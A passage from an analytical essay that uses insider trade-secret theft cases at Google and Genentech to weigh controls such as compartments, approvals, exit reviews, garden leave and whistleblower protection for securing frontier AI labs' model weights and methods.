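In the Google case, prosecutors described seven categories of stolen secrets and said Google already restricted them to people whose work involved them. Ding worked on GPU software, yet he took designs for TPUs and a custom network card. Narrower compartments might have kept those designs from him. At Genentech, the secrets at issue included formulation information for five drugs: the four JHL was copying and the cancer drug Tecentriq. A separate compartment for each drug could have kept most of that information from Lam, if a principal scientist could still do her job with access to only one or two.

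A company probably can't compartmentalize everything without badly slowing its own research. Senior people are valuable partly because they carry lessons from one project to another, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. The company could start by compartmentalizing the few methods it expects to stay secret for years.

Two-party authorization has a similar drawback, which grows with the number of requests. If 100 people each make one request a week involving weights, and each request takes an approver ten minutes, approvers spend about 17 hours a week on them. If 500 researchers each need approval for documents three times a week, also at ten minutes per request, the approvers' work rises to 250 hours a week, more than six full-time jobs, and researchers have to wait for each approval. Approvers with that workload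 would probably start approving everything.

A company also shouldn't let employees pick their own approver. In three of the four thefts, a current or former colleague helped: Lucy Xi sent GSK research to her husband, Quach borrowed Lam's login, and a former intern scanned Ding's badge, though the intern may not have known what the scans were for.

### Genentech with three more rules

Suppose Genentech had introduced three rules in January 2013, a few months before Lam began downloading for JHL. Each December, staff would have to declare any work they or anyone in their household did for a competitor, and Genentech would check some of the answers. Anyone who wanted more than 50 documents from DocLink in a week would need approval from someone outside their team. Whenever an employee left, Genentech would search the past year's logs and inspect the employee's company devices.

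Disclosure would have had the best chance of stopping Lam. Her husband Allen was a JHL consultant with stock options and a JHL email address, so a truthful answer in December 2013 would have revealed his tie to the company. Genentech could then have moved her away from the four drugs that JHL was copying. But she would more likely have lied, as she did when she told colleagues that her trip to Taiwan was a vacation.

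Whether she got away with the lie would have depended on how often Genentech checked the answers. It would have had three annual rounds to catch her before the anonymous tip of October 2016. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose half of the checks on liars succeeded. Checking one answer in ten each year would have given Genentech a 14 percent chance of catching her over the three rounds, while checking half of its senior scientists each year would have given it a 58 percent chance. A form with few checks behind it would probably have failed to catch her.

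Even a successful check that December would have come after a lot of damage. Genentech says Allen had already spent six weeks at JHL that fall with copies of many, if not all, of the documents his wife, Xanthe, had collected. She had critiqued five of the tests JHL was using on its version of Rituxan and explained why Genentech's were better. On October 29 she had sent the founders a plan for developing the drug's formulation.

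The rule on bulk access would have missed her almost entirely. She emailed two test procedures in December 2013, one in January 2014 and eleven other documents that February. Even 400 documents spread over the 41 months between her first downloads for JHL and the tip would average only about ten a month. A limit of ten documents a week would have caught the batch of eleven, but it would also have flagged many scientists doing legitimate work.

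The limit might have hindered Quach, who copied hundreds of documents in three visits to Lam's home in July 2017. If there were 300, he would have needed either approval or six weeks at the permitted rate, and he left for China in August. But by then Genentech was watching Lam at the FBI's request, and a refusal might have alerted her.

Exit review would have done little to stop the known leaks. Lam had not left Genentech, her husband had resigned in 1998, and John Chan had never worked there. Genentech fired Quach in April 2017, but he did not apply to JHL until May and then used Lam's login, so a review of his own account in April would probably have found nothing.

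The review might have caught some of the other Genentech employees who took documents to JHL. But the IRS says chief executive Racho Jordanov's conduct began in 2011, before JHL existed, so employees may have taken some of the documents before any of the three rules applied.

| What reached JHL | With the three rules |
|---|---|
| Documents from May to December 2013 | Still leaked |
| Small batches from 2014 to October 2016 | Still leaked, unless a check exposed Lam |
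| Coaching in Taiwan in December 2013 | Probably still leaked |
| Coaching on later calls | Still leaked, unless a check exposed Lam |
| Factory procedures that Quach copied in July 2017 | Mostly stopped |
| Documents that other recruits brought | Perhaps partly stopped |

The coaching is the hardest part to prevent. Rules about documents don't cover two and a half years of almost weekly calls with Chan, or a 27-minute video call with JHL's co-founder Rose Lin on April 23, 2015. If Genentech had exposed and fired Lam in early 2014, the flow of documents would have stopped, but JHL could have hired her openly and drawn on her 27 years of experience.

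### Controls for weights that the cases cannot test

The biotech cases don't show whether egress limits, confidential computing or interfaces that let people use a file without copying it work, because nobody in these cases had to get past one. DocLink kept Genentech's documents in one place behind a password but let authorized staff download them, so it resembled a weights server without the most important restriction.

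AI companies can get better evidence from the outside testing that RAND asks for at level 3. For example, the testers could try to remove a dummy file the size of a model. A successful attempt would show what to fix, though a failed one wouldn't prove that the weights are safe, since the testers may have missed a route. It is much harder to stage a realistic test of whether a researcher will explain a training method to a friend.

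The tests should include contractors' access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the security blog attacksurfaceai, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Vetting and exit rules that apply only to a company's own employees would not cover that route.

### Knowledge that leaves with the employee

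File controls can't protect the algorithmic secrets that researchers remember, such as a good mix of training data, the settings that keep a long training run stable, or the results of an expensive experiment that failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realize that something they know is secret. A company can fix that with little effort by telling people before they leave which methods it considers confidential.

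In much of the United States, a company could also try a non-compete agreement, which temporarily bars a former employee from working for a rival. California voids nearly all of these agreements under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, and since 2024 it has treated them as void wherever the employee signed them. Its courts also reject the argument, called "inevitable disclosure," that someone can't do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not let a judge block a new job merely because of what the person knows.

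The companies also benefit from this freedom. They hire heavily from one another, and a researcher might refuse to join a company that could later keep them out of the field for a year.

Garden leave is a partial substitute for a non-compete. The employee gives notice and stays on the payroll but loses access and doesn't start the new job until the notice period ends. In California an employer can offer this but generally can't impose it, because most employees may quit immediately. An employee who accepts the pay and remains employed still can't do competing work. A court might treat a long compulsory notice period as a non-compete. British law is more permissive, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff there to paid non-competes of up to a year.

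The value of a delay depends on how fast the field moves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the methods known to a researcher who returns after six months would need about 1.7 times as much computing power as the current best, and after a year about 2.8 times as much. These are averages, though, and a method that no one else has discovered could be just as valuable at the end of the year.

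Six months' pay, even for a very highly paid researcher, is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Paid leave therefore seems worth the cost for the few people who know the most important methods. It doesn't protect against someone like Lam, who shared what she knew while still employed.

Exit review is cheaper and works in any state. It starts with closing the departing employee's account. In 2016 the medical supplier Henry Schein accused a former employee of emailing company data to herself, keeping her work laptop for weeks and logging in after she resigned, according to the law firm Mintz (2016).

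The company sued on June 9, and a federal court in California ruled on a preliminary injunction by June 22. Genentech held back at the government's request and sued two years after its tip. A fast court order may stop a new employer's use of the documents before its engineers have learned much from them, but it can't make people forget a training method.

An exit review should begin when someone gives notice and cover at least the previous year, because Ding's main uploads had ended almost eight months before he resigned. The company can inspect its own laptops freely, but it usually needs consent or a court order to inspect personal devices, and California limits when employers can demand passwords to personal accounts. A signed promise that the person no longer has any company material is a poor substitute for inspection, as the cases of Ding and Yunhai Li showed.

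The law may deter the companies that receive secrets more than the employees who take them. The Lams got six months each, as Pearce IP reported, but JHL had to abandon four drugs. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) describes October 2026 sanctions that also targeted recipients. An established AI company has a lot to lose by accepting a rival's files from a new hire, so it has good reason to refuse them, but a start-up with no other way to catch up has less reason to do so.

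### Monitoring law and whistleblowers

California's privacy law requires large employers to tell staff what personal data they collect and why. The state also makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had read his messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had properly warned him beforehand.

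These rules give a company plenty of freedom to log openly who accesses the weights, but very little to listen secretly to researchers' conversations, even though a secret shared in conversation may leave no other trace. A company should probably accept that gap in monitoring, because staff who expected their employer to listen would stop talking about their work.

Whistleblowers are a harder problem because they can look just like thieves. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous might download test results unrelated to their own project, send them to a personal account and contact someone outside. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover giving the secret to a journalist, and it doesn't clearly protect someone who copies thousands of files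 in case they turn out to be evidence. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 shows how such a dispute can arise. The company accused him of leaking a document. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the document contained ideas about safety, that he had shared it with three outside researchers for comment, and that his earlier memo to the board about weak security had caused trouble. OpenAI denied that raising those concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, which is a good argument for having someone independent of management review such a case before the company fires anyone.

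The tip about Lam showed that companies also benefit from protecting people who speak up. If employees learn that people who report problems get investigated, they may stop reporting them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at level 2 for algorithmic secrets, below the level at which they introduce behavior monitoring. That order seems right, because a trusted reporting channel costs little and doesn't depend on anyone writing the right software rule.

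### A more skillful thief

Several of these insiders were careless. Lam named her folders after JHL, and Ding told investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying Google's. A government that wanted a frontier model would recruit someone with the right access, train them and wait. Capable insiders act covertly, and RUSI warns that the best ones may never be found. If so, controls that would have caught the insiders in these cases may not protect a frontier lab against more capable ones.

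Disclosure forms, exit reviews and behavior monitoring exploit a thief's mistakes, so they work better on careless people. The cases therefore probably make these controls look more effective than they would be against a spy, which is a serious objection to relying on them. Legal deterrence would be even less effective against a spy. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually prove an intent to benefit a foreign government with communications, payments or a documented relationship. A competent intelligence service would try to leave no such evidence, and its officers could stay abroad.

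The objection applies less to controls that limit what anyone can do. If an egress limit holds, a trained agent needs as long to copy the model as an amateur does. A compartment protects its contents equally well from skilled and unskilled people outside it, as long as nobody inside shares the contents.

Failures are also more informative than successes here. Merck's detection of Quadri's alleged copying is weak evidence of how its systems would handle a spy, but controls that failed against Ding would probably not have stopped a professional either. Companies also still have to stop amateurs. The judge who acquitted Ding of espionage found no indication that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, MLex reported, but Google still lost the documents.

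The objection is partly right. A state could recruit both of the people who approve a transfer, hack the system that enforces an egress limit, or tamper with the hardware. None of the eleven biotech cases involved anything like this. In 2026 attacksurfaceai put frontier companies' security at roughly RAND's level 3, which is not meant to stop states. That rating is higher than the outside estimates from 2025, but it is only an opinion.

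Companies that expect a state attacker should study spy cases as well as trade secret cases. Even the FBI, whose job included catching spies, failed to stop one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, from selling secrets to Moscow on and off for more than twenty years.
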